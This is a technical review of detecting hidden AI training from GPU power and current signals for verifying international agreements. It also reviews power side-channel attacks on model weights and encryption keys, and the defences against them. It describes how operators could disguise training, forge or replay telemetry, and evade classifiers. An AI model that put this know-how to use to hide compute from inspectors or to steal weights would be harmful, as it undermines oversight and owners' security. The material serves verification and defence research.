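The backward pass in training takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude that training unavoidably uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. But a power meter doesn't measure the number of tokens, and a GPU that trains on 1,000 tokens may use about as much energy as one that runs only the forward pass on 3,000. Rahman and Tajdari also tested 286 ways of running a model without training it, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was within the range for training. An inspector therefore needs to know how the power changes over time as well as how high it is.

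The clearest clue is the optimiser update, when the current signal briefly becomes quieter. Gargiulo and Kulp measure this as

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median),

using the strength of the signal from their current probe. If the strength is normally 10 units and falls to 3 during the update, the depth is 0.7. Forward and backward passes are fairly steady and give values near zero. An idle GPU also goes quiet, but the little signal it gives is mostly high-frequency noise, while the signal during an update is mostly below 10 kilohertz.

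Nearly all of the signal from AI workloads is below 20 kilohertz, so the probe does not need to be especially fast. Accuracy stayed between 92 and 97% as Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate from 9.8 million to 38,000 readings a second.

### When telemetry can be trusted

Rahman and Tajdari used NVML telemetry, which is free to collect and needs no extra hardware. Whether an inspector can trust it depends on who might be cheating. A cloud company that checks its own customers controls the machine's main software, so the customers cannot easily alter the readings. If the company itself is under inspection, the readings pass through software that it controls. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed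 log. A better classifier would not help, because the company could replay readings recorded during real inference.

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would need counters that the operator cannot alter, signed messages that nobody can replay, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the protected counters and firmware do not exist yet.

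Monfared and colleagues propose timed challenges instead. The inspector sends the GPU a problem based on a fresh random number, then checks both the answer and how long it took. A GPU that is busy with other work should answer late. A late answer can indicate that the GPU was busy, but not whether it was training. The challenges also use power.

An external meter can also expose activity that GPU telemetry misses. Rahman and Tajdari ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer plugged into a metered socket. The computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than NVML reported for the GPU when it ran ordinary AI and scientific programs, and 180 to 230 watts more when it ran some kinds of disguised training.

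### Learning from labelled examples

The usual way to detect training is with a classifier that has learned from labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, totalling about 117 GPU-hours. They logged nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock frequency. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to classify 30-second windows. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those that contained no training.

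The paper presents this as a test without disguised workloads, but the windows came from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include most of the 421 disguised ones. Other tests are better evidence of how the classifier would do on new work. Accuracy was 97.6% on ordinary workloads absent from the training data, and above 99% on each GPU model when the classifier was trained only on the other eight. Training on a single GPU model was much less reliable, and classifiers trained on one consumer card were often right less than half the time on data-centre cards.

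Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski probe instead of telemetry. They recorded 17 language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters on one H200, with ten five-second traces of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. They added ten traces each of 25 non-AI workloads, counting an idle GPU as one, which gives

17 × 4 × 10 + 25 × 10 = 930 traces.

The classifier was 97% accurate on models absent from its training data, compared with 55% for always answering "training". Each model used the same batch size and text length for ordinary training and for inference, so the classifier could not rely on differences in either. The main weakness is that "inference" included only reading prompts, not decoding, which takes up much of a chat service's time.

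The method worked less well when Tom Kimpson tried to reuse it for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He rebuilt two versions of the classifier from Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces and applied them to his own H200 recordings. One version labelled every window of declared prefill as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of these windows but completely missed one run of disguised training. The comparison is slightly unfair because the two sets of recordings used different sampling rates and filtering, and the rebuilt classifier reached only 91% accuracy on the original traces. An inspector who borrowed a classifier from another laboratory would face the same problem.

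Both teams also tried to disguise training as other work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected an average of 95.2% of windows from disguises it had not seen before. That average leaves out two kinds of disguise designed with inside knowledge of an earlier classifier, for which it detected 87% and 43% of windows. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to catch, at 99.6% or more. Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% as Rahman and Tajdari's average for unseen disguises, but that figure is for the whole collection. Once the classifier had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

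Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising training. Detection was at least 99% for three and 48 to 88% for the fourth. An extra rule that checks for the dip in power at the optimiser update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The rule added no false alarms on the recordings used to set it, but it added some on others. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69% on the four models for which they report the slowdown.

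### Learning only the declared work

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that operators could fool a simple classifier at moderate cost. They suggest that the inspector get temporary access to the code and record how the chips behave while the operator runs its usual approved workloads. If later readings differ from the recordings, the inspector asks to see the code again. This signature check doesn't need to learn from examples of forbidden work.

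Kimpson tested a signature check on one H200 with a current probe. It works as follows:

1. Record the declared work, which here was decode, prefill and idling. Reduce each five-second window to 25 numbers that describe the shape of the signal but not its size.
2. Train an isolation forest on these numbers. This program repeatedly splits the windows into groups at random. A window that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual.
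3. Use separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 5% of their windows exceed.
4. Score a new window every second, and raise an alarm when three out of five in a row are above the threshold.

The recordings cover 23.4 hours and 62 runs. At least 99.9% of the windows with disguised training were above the threshold. A separate day of testing included 192 episodes, each 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, of training hidden in declared inference. Four were cut off when a recording ended, and the monitor detected the other 188. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on.

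The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, during the 8.35 hours when the GPU was idle. It raised none during the 0.475 hours of decode, but with so little data, the true false-alarm rate during decode could still be as high as 6.3 an hour at 95% confidence. The test day included no prefill.

The three-out-of-five rule also gives less protection than it seems to, because the windows overlap. They last five seconds and start one second apart, so a single brief disturbance can appear in five of them. If the windows were independent and each had a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, three or more out of five would do so only about once in 100,000 tries.

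A classifier that Kimpson trained on recordings from the same GPU also caught all 188 episodes. It raised three false alarms during decode and none while the GPU was idle. The two methods differed most on undeclared non-AI programs, where the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier raised no alarms. Both results were correct, because the signature check is meant to detect undeclared work and the classifier is meant to detect training.

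The check depends heavily on the reference recordings. If they leave out something the operator does legitimately, the monitor may raise constant alarms, which makes it useless but is easy to notice. With only decode in the reference, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. A faulty reference can also make the monitor miss training without raising any alarm on declared work. In one such test, it missed all 188 training episodes. The inspector therefore has to witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training. The working monitor flagged all of the known training, and the one that failed silently flagged 0.17%. Some of this training should closely resemble the declared work, since a damaged monitor may still detect obvious training.

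References also need to cover several days. A short reference from a single run flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of decode from other days. The full reference, recorded over several sessions, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows across five days.

| Study | Measurement | Hardware and models | Learns from | Disguised training detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | NVML, once a second | Nine GPU models; trained models of up to 70 billion parameters | Labelled training and other work | 43–100% for unseen disguises |
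| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, about 10 million readings a second | One H200; 17 models of 4 to 21 billion parameters | Labelled training and other work | 48–100% for unseen disguises; at least 98% with the extra rule |
| *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* | Current probe, about 200,000 readings a second | One H200; one model of 168 million parameters | Declared work only | At least 99.9% |

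The results in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because each study tested different disguises. Kimpson did not test the kind of disguise that was hardest to detect in the other two studies. Rahman and Tajdari also tested an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it, which Kimpson did not. The declared work in his study was also unusually simple, because he used only one small model. A commercial service may run dozens of much larger models under changing load, and the reference would have to include all of them.

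### One meter for a whole data centre

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham used simulated data to test whether a single power meter for a whole facility could detect training. The GPUs in a large training job pause together to exchange results, about once a second in the simulation, whereas GPUs running inference for many users have no shared rhythm.

The rhythm of training drifts because one slow GPU delays the rest. To allow for this, the detector cuts a five-minute trace into overlapping 16-second pieces and calculates how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next. In a plot of frequency over time, training should give a continuous line, while inference gives scattered noise.

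With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of windows, the method detected at least 96% of training windows when the operator did not try to hide the training. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 hertz.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. If it averages over one second and the training cycle also lasts one second, every reading covers a full cycle, so the readings barely change and detection falls to 32%. Server management sensors that report once a second would be too slow.

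The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of the windows, but an inspector can combine windows over a whole day. Suppose a share p of training-free windows would score at least as high as the latest one. The inspector starts with the number 1 and, after each window, multiplies it by

1 ÷ (2 × √p).

A suspicious window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and an ordinary one with p = 0.25 leaves it unchanged. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000. When the GPU isn't training a model, each window multiplies the total by 1 on average, so the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most 0.1% if the windows are independent. This method caught 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day. In small-scale training, that disguise also required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

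This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the single-GPU studies because all the power traces were simulated, and nobody has checked the model of inference against a real facility. Choukse and colleagues recorded a production job whose power swings covered a wider range of frequencies than the detector searches, so the detector could miss some real training. Equipment that smooths the load, such as the EasyRider rack filter, could also hide the signal, so the meter would have to be between that equipment and the GPUs.

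Innocent work can also look like training. Bulk inference may repeat in a regular cycle, and an A100's power management produced a signal between 0.31 and 0.45 hertz.

### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single GPU. If the same rate held across 10,000 GPUs, there would be

10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour,

or one about every three seconds. If each took ten minutes to investigate, roughly 190 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times. The figure is also very uncertain, since it comes from one alarm on a mostly idle GPU. At the upper limit for decode, 10,000 busy GPUs would produce 63,000 false alarms an hour.

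The NVML classifier would have a similar problem if the inspector acted on every window. With 120 half-minute windows an hour and an error rate of 3.06%, it would wrongly flag

10,000 × 120 × 0.0306 ≈ 36,700 windows an hour.

Around 300 GPUs would be under false suspicion at any moment.

To reduce false alarms to one a day across the site, each GPU would have to run for an average of 240,000 hours between false alarms, about 27,000 times longer than in Kimpson's test. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 720,000 GPU-hours without an alarm, which 10,000 GPUs could complete in three days. The difficulty would be making sure that they ran only declared work during the trial.

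An inspector could instead act only when alarms start on many GPUs at once, since a large training run uses many together. At 1,100 false alarms an hour, about three would start in an average ten-second interval. If they were independent, 20 or more would start in the same interval less than once in a thousand years. A hidden job on 500 GPUs should easily set off more than 20. But false alarms will not always be independent, because a software update or a sudden change in demand could alter the signal on thousands of GPUs at once. The operator would therefore need to announce updates in advance, and the reference would have to cover busy and quiet periods. This rule would also miss training on only a few GPUs, which matters less if the agreement covers only large runs.

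### Following up an alarm

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which calls for an investigation but does not prove a violation. The easiest first steps are to check the probe, see whether nearby GPUs changed at the same time, and ask the operator what was running. These checks would probably explain many alarms, such as those caused by a new model or a repair.

If power draw doesn't show whether a GPU is training a model, the inspector needs other evidence. Scher and Thiergart describe re-running small parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and checking that the results match, a method they estimate is one to five years from being ready. For a declared training run, the operator would have to keep the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors could also read the code, though that threatens the operator's secrets,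 and they might not be shown the code that ran. Baker and colleagues suggest network taps, which record the data passing between chips and can help to confirm that the declared work took place.

Re-running the declared work shows that it could have produced the declared results, but the same machine may have done other work too. Power gives only a loose limit on how much. Kimpson and colleagues calculated this for an A100 that can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Suppose declared work uses 42% of that capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. Depending mainly on the data, each operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, so the inspector cannot account for up to

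131 trillion × 1.09 picojoules ≈ 143 watts.

Uncertainty about idle power adds 41 watts, bringing the total to 184 watts. The hidden operations that use the least energy take about 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power about 361 trillion of them per second, which is 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity.

This is a worst case that assumes every uncertainty favours the operator at once. A schedule that Kimpson and colleagues constructed still hid 0.41 times the declared capacity. If the inspector can re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose further restrictions, the worst case falls to 0.059 times the capacity.

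Inspectors can then add up the computing they have confirmed and compare it with what the site could have done in the same period. Even when a site reports honestly, there is a gap, because training programs often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared as 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. To find out whether repeated calculations explain the difference, inspectors need details of how the program ran. Both sides also need to agree on who keeps the power recordings, since similar traces can help someone copy a model's architecture.

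## Testing whether a defence works

The same power readings can help an inspector find hidden training and help an attacker identify a customer's model, so blocking them has a price. An evaluator has to measure what a defence achieves and what it costs:

1. Attack the undefended system and record the success rate, the number of traces or requests, and the time taken. If the attack fails here, its later failure proves nothing about the defence.
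2. Switch on the defence and change nothing else.
3. Repeat the same attack with the same number of traces, then with more.
4. Give the attacker a full description of the defence and let them redesign the attack, including retraining any classifier on defended traces.
5. Report the remaining leakage or cost beside the price in speed, energy, accuracy and lost readings. Use several loads, since one of the fixes for GateBleed cost under 2% of run time or 30% depending on how often the processor switched programs.

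The MACPruning defence shows why the informed attacker matters. In each run, it randomly skips some of the input pixels that matter least to a network's accuracy. This shifts later operations in time and changes the running sums that correlation analysis must predict. Its designers concluded that the number of traces needed for an attack would grow exponentially.

In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version of the defence for a small microcontroller because the original code was not public. The program has to check whether each pixel is important, and each outcome leaves a trace of a different length and shape. They used these shapes to label every operation, removed the skipped pixels from their predictions, and joined the traces of the important operations together. Ordinary correlation analysis then recovered 96% of the important weights among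 the first eight in each neuron. They argue that a version without these visible checks would also fail, because it would still treat important and unimportant weights differently.

### Restricting telemetry

Until late 2020, any user of a typical Linux machine could read Intel's RAPL energy counters. *PLATYPUS* (Lipp, Kogler and colleagues) used them to extract an encryption key from an SGX enclave, a protected region of an Intel processor that even the operating system cannot read. The counter for the processor cores updated every 50 microseconds, 20 times as often as the documentation stated. With little other activity on the machine, the attack took 2 million traces and 26 hours. Under more realistic conditions, 16 million traces collected over 277 hours gave 12 of the key's 16 bytes, leaving four that the attackers could quickly find by trying every combination.

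Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* describes two responses. A Linux update lets only administrators read the energy counters. But SGX is supposed to protect data from administrators too, so Intel also changed the processor's microcode to filter the readings whenever SGX is on.

The filter did not stop every attack in the paper. One attack locates the operating system's kernel in memory in about 20 seconds, because accessing valid and invalid addresses uses different amounts of energy. Lipp and colleagues repeated it on a patched processor and saw no significant change in its success rate. Intel had said that the update did not cover this attack. The test used an early filter, which Intel has since replaced, so the result is weak evidence about current processors. In 2024, Intel also extended the filter to another register that reported the same energy. An evaluator should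 therefore list every way to read the energy data before concluding that a restriction works.

NVIDIA also relied on restriction in its response to Energon, the attack that identified models from nvidia-smi readings. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, NVIDIA said that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as confidential computing and MIG, and that it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest, but did not test, hiding the power and temperature sensors from ordinary users and showing them only figures such as utilisation and memory use. Memory use could reveal a model's size more directly than power does, so a test of this defence should retrain the classifier on the remaining readings. It should also include timing, because throttling can turn a hidden power difference into a visible delay.

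### Adding noise or coarser readings

Suppose every reading contains random noise with variance σ², independent of the noise in other readings. The variance of a sum of N readings is Nσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides the variance by N², so

standard deviation of the average = √(Nσ² ÷ N²) = σ ÷ √N.

A hundred readings cut the noise to a tenth, and the difference between two secrets stays the same.

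Intel gives the example of a program that uses 169 joules with one set of data and 171 with another, while the filter reports values anywhere from 165 to 185. If the filter adds evenly spread noise with a 20-joule range to the true value, the noise has a standard deviation of 20 ÷ √12 = 5.8 joules. An attacker who knows both averages in advance needs an error below 1 joule, half the gap. For 99% confidence, that takes

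N = (2.33 × 5.8 ÷ 1)² ≈ 180 runs.

At one run a second, this takes three minutes. A gap 100 times smaller would need 10,000 times as many runs, which would take about three weeks.

(Read literally, Intel's example has the filter choosing from the same range whatever the data, in which case averaging would not help. But such a counter would be useless for measuring energy. Intel's own comparison shows the noise shrinking over longer periods, from a typical error of 5–15% over 100 milliseconds to under 2% over one second.)

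PLATYPUS reports that the success rate of its kernel attack fell to 22% when other programs loaded the processor to 50%. Taking ten times as many measurements raised the rate to 46%.

Adding noise can still be worthwhile if it makes an attack impractically slow. Adding noise with ten times the standard deviation of the existing noise raises the total variance 101-fold, and the number of traces the attacker needs rises by the same factor. A 26-hour attack would then take 109 days. That would protect a key that changes every month, but Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues point out in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) that neural networks have no equivalent of a key change. An attacker can keep collecting traces for as long as the owner uses the same weights.

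Coarser readings have a similar weakness. Rounding to the nearest 10 joules turns both 169 and 171 joules into 170. But RAPL reports a running total, so an attacker can let the program run 1,000 times and compare totals of 169,000 and 171,000 joules. Rounding works better when the attacker cannot repeat the secret computation.

### Masking and shuffling

Masking splits each sensitive value into random shares. Take a weight of 77 on a chip that counts from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0. The chip picks a random number, say 200, as one share. The other share is 77 − 200 = −123, which wraps round to 133. To multiply the weight by 3, the chip multiplies each share separately:

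200 × 3 = 600, which wraps round to 88

133 × 3 = 399, which wraps round to 143

88 + 143 = 231 = 77 × 3

In the next run, the shares might be 15 and 62. Each share is equally likely to be any number, so the power used to process it does not depend on the weight. Steps such as ReLU are harder to mask because neither share alone shows whether the total is negative, so these steps need special circuits and more random numbers.

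Dubey and colleagues masked a small network that reads handwritten digits, running on an FPGA. Its weights are all +1 or −1, and the shares combine through a logical operation instead of addition. The t-values exceeded 4.5 throughout the computation when the random number generators were off. With them on, 2 million traces showed no leak except at the start, when the chip loads the input pixels. The design protects the weights and does not try to hide the inputs.

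The masked versions needed 4.7 to 5.4 times as much logic but only 3% more time, partly because extra circuits kept the slower masked adder from delaying everything else. In the smaller version, random number generators took up 36% of the logic. An earlier design, *MaskedNet* (2019), more than doubled the run time, from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles. For one part of the computation, it tried to equalise power use instead of masking, and that part leaked after about 40,000 traces.

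A t-test may find no leak only because the equipment is not sensitive enough. To check their equipment, Dubey and colleagues tested 32 copies of a single masked gate. With 500,000 traces, the ordinary t-test found no leak, but a test of squared deviations found a clear one. This shows that the equipment could detect leaks and that an attacker who combines information from both shares may still succeed. A simpler version of the gate leaked in the ordinary test after about 270,000 traces, because signals arriving at slightly different times briefly recombined the shares.

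Such tests are slow. When Dubey and colleagues tested a full inference, each trace had 15 million samples, so collecting 2 million traces took a week and calculating one plot of t-values took three days. They therefore tested only short windows of the computation in their later versions.

Shuffling changes the order of operations in each run. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and starts at a random one, a given neuron's computation happens at any particular moment in only one run out of 1,000. This divides the correlation by 1,000 and multiplies the number of traces an attack needs by 1,000², or a million. But an informed attacker can add up the power at all 1,000 positions. The sum always contains the target once, along with 1,000 times the noise variance, so the attack needs only about 1,000 times as many traces as it would without shuffling. Dubey and colleagues also looked for leaks in the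 frequency content of the traces, where the order of operations matters less. They found none with 2 million traces, but masking was also on, so the test did not measure how well shuffling works alone.

Neither method suits a finished commercial chip whose circuits nobody can change. For Google's Edge TPU, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, instead trained several versions of each layer's weights and chose one at random for each inference. In a two-layer network, two versions per layer cut the highest t-value in the second layer from 312 to 101. For a fixed leak, t grows with the square root of the number of traces, so reaching the original value would take about

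(312 ÷ 101)² ≈ 9.5

times as many. In the first layer, t fell only from 155 to 152, which Kurian and colleagues attribute to leakage from the inputs.

With eight very different versions, most of the second layer's t-values fell below 4.5, although the peak stayed slightly above. This test used 20,000 traces, compared with 100,000 in the earlier one. With five times as many traces, a t-value of 4.5 would become about 10, so the lower values are partly due to the smaller number of traces. The evaluation also relies on t-tests rather than attempts to recover weights. An attacker who knew the defence could try to sort the traces by version and attack each group separately.

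| Defence | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (Dubey and colleagues) | 4.7–5.4× the logic, 3% more time | No leak beyond the input layer with 2 million traces |
| Masking and equalised power (*MaskedNet*) | 2.3× the time | Equalised part leaked after about 40,000 traces |
| Several weight versions (Kurian and colleagues) | 2.6–5.6× the time, accuracy from 1.3 points lower to 0.6 higher | Lower t-values, but still above 4.5 at the peaks |

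Energy figures are rarer. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) cites one masked design that used 5.5 times as much energy with only 64% more chip area, so area is a poor guide to energy use. Disturbing the timing of activation functions adds much less overhead. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) reports 2.8 to 11% for one large layer.

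Chips that process the same input on many multiplication units in parallel may not need masking. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) puts the theoretical limit for extracting weights at about 15 such units. This limit applies to measurements of the chip's overall power. A probe above one small area could pick up fewer units, so the limit may not protect a device that an attacker can open.

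### Caps on energy, time and tokens

A cap limits the damage from a costly input without having to recognise it as an attack. Suppose a service runs the 8B model whose requests used 63 + 1.28 × N joules for N output tokens. The operator records 10,000 ordinary requests and finds an average of 100 tokens, or 191 joules. The operator then counts how many answers each possible cap would cut short:

| Cap on output tokens | Ordinary answers cut short | Highest energy per request | Multiple of the average |
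|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 500 (5%) | 391 J | 2.0 |
| 384 | 100 (1%) | 555 J | 2.9 |
| 512 | 10 (0.1%) | 718 J | 3.8 |

The best choice depends on how much harm a failed request does. At a million requests a day, the middle cap would cut short 10,000 ordinary answers. The operator should choose the cap on one set of requests and count failures on another, because a cap fitted to a sample looks better on that sample than on new requests. Measuring rare failures also requires a large sample, since 10 failures in 10,000 requests is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 5 to 18 in 10,000.

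The average can hide unfair results because the same text takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Gu and colleagues warn that caps reduce both usefulness and fairness. A low cap can also ruin a reasoning model's answers, as it did for Qwen3-8B on maths problems.

An attacker who knows the cap will aim just below it. If 10% of requests end just below the 512-token cap, average energy rises by a factor of 1 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1.28. The operator also needs to limit each customer's total tokens, because a customer allowed 100 requests a minute could still use 72 kilojoules a minute, an average of 1.2 kilowatts, which is more than one H200 can draw.

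It also matters where the cap is applied. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work entering a computationally heavy step from limits on the output leaving it. An object detector that limits only its final list of boxes has already spent time comparing all the false candidates. Similarly, a language service that limits the visible answer but not the hidden reasoning leaves most of its computation open to attack.

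Tokens are usually the easiest quantity to cap. A time limit would reject ordinary requests more often when the server was busy, and NVML's energy counter is too slow to enforce an energy limit on a short request, even if the GPU served only one customer.

### Who loses the readings

Intel says no explicit use of RAPL requires access for ordinary programs. But Arne Tarara writes in *RAPL, SGX and energy filtering* that developers who try to reduce software's energy use rely on RAPL extensively. Since the Linux change, their tools need administrator rights, which a company may refuse to grant. Operators also use the readings to manage heat and share power between servers. Filtering does not affect the processor's own power limits, which still use the unfiltered values.

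Researchers and attackers can both overcome the filter's noise by measuring for longer. Restricting who gets the readings is therefore better than adding noise to everyone's. An operator could keep detailed readings for its own staff and give each customer one energy total per job. The total should cover only that customer's estimated use, since a figure for the whole card would include the activity of other customers sharing it.

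Inspectors are harder to accommodate because the operator may be hiding something from them. A company could switch off telemetry for good security reasons and remove evidence of undeclared training at the same time. An agreement should therefore specify which telemetry stays on and who receives it. A probe on the supply cable that reports only to the inspector would keep its readings from other customers, though the inspector could still learn something about the operator's models.

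### What confidential computing covers

Confidential computing uses hardware to isolate a customer's program and data from everyone else on a machine, including the machine's owner. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that customers can also check remotely that the expected code is running on genuine hardware before they send any data.

On NVIDIA's H100, the system encrypts all traffic between the GPU and a protected virtual machine on the CPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves its own memory and its NVLink traffic unencrypted, while the newer B100 encrypts both. The performance loss can be small. NVIDIA measured losses of 3.6 to 4.1% in several tests with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 GPUs.

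Encryption hides data but not the physical effects of processing it. PLATYPUS showed this for SGX, where power readings exposed keys inside encrypted memory. An attacker who controlled the operating system could make the enclave repeat a single instruction any number of times. Lipp and colleagues conclude that masking is not enough against such an attacker. Masking relies on fresh random shares in every run, but the shares stay the same while one instruction repeats, so the attacker can average out the noise.

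| Signal | Effect of confidential mode on an H100 |
|---|---|
| GPU performance counters | Switched off |
| Power and temperature in nvidia-smi | NVIDIA advises disabling them; the evaluator should check |
| Server power from the management controller | Probably still available to the machine's owner |
| Supply current and electromagnetic field | Still measurable |
| Response times and packet sizes | Still visible on the network |

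NVIDIA says it disables the performance counters specifically to prevent side-channel attacks. These counters are separate from the power sensors Energon used. The management controller matters because this technology is supposed to keep out the machine's owner, among others. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) assumes the attacker has access through that controller.

Splitting the GPU with MIG does not close the remaining gaps. *Veiled Pathways* reports side channels between MIG partitions, NVIDIA's strictest form of isolation. Forough and colleagues list leakage during token-by-token generation as an open problem. An evaluator should run the same attack with confidential mode off and on, both as the machine's owner and as another customer.

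### Checklist for a claim that a defence works

1. **Undefended result.** The attack succeeded on the same device before the defence was on.
2. **Equal effort.** Both tests used the same number of traces, or the paper corrects for the difference.
3. **Informed attacker.** Someone who knew the defence redesigned the attack and retrained any classifier.
4. **Named secret.** The claim specifies weights, inputs or architecture, and the test varied that secret.
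5. **Working instruments.** The equipment detected a known leak of a similar size.
6. **Other routes.** The test covered other counters, management interfaces, timing and, if the attacker could reach the device, probes.
7. **Full price.** The paper measured time, energy and accuracy on the defended system under realistic load.
8. **Ordinary users.** For a cap, the paper counts failed requests in a separate sample and gives the highest cost still allowed.
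9. **Lost readings.** The paper identifies who can no longer measure the system and what they used the readings for.
10. **Current version.** The tested hardware, firmware and software match what people now use.
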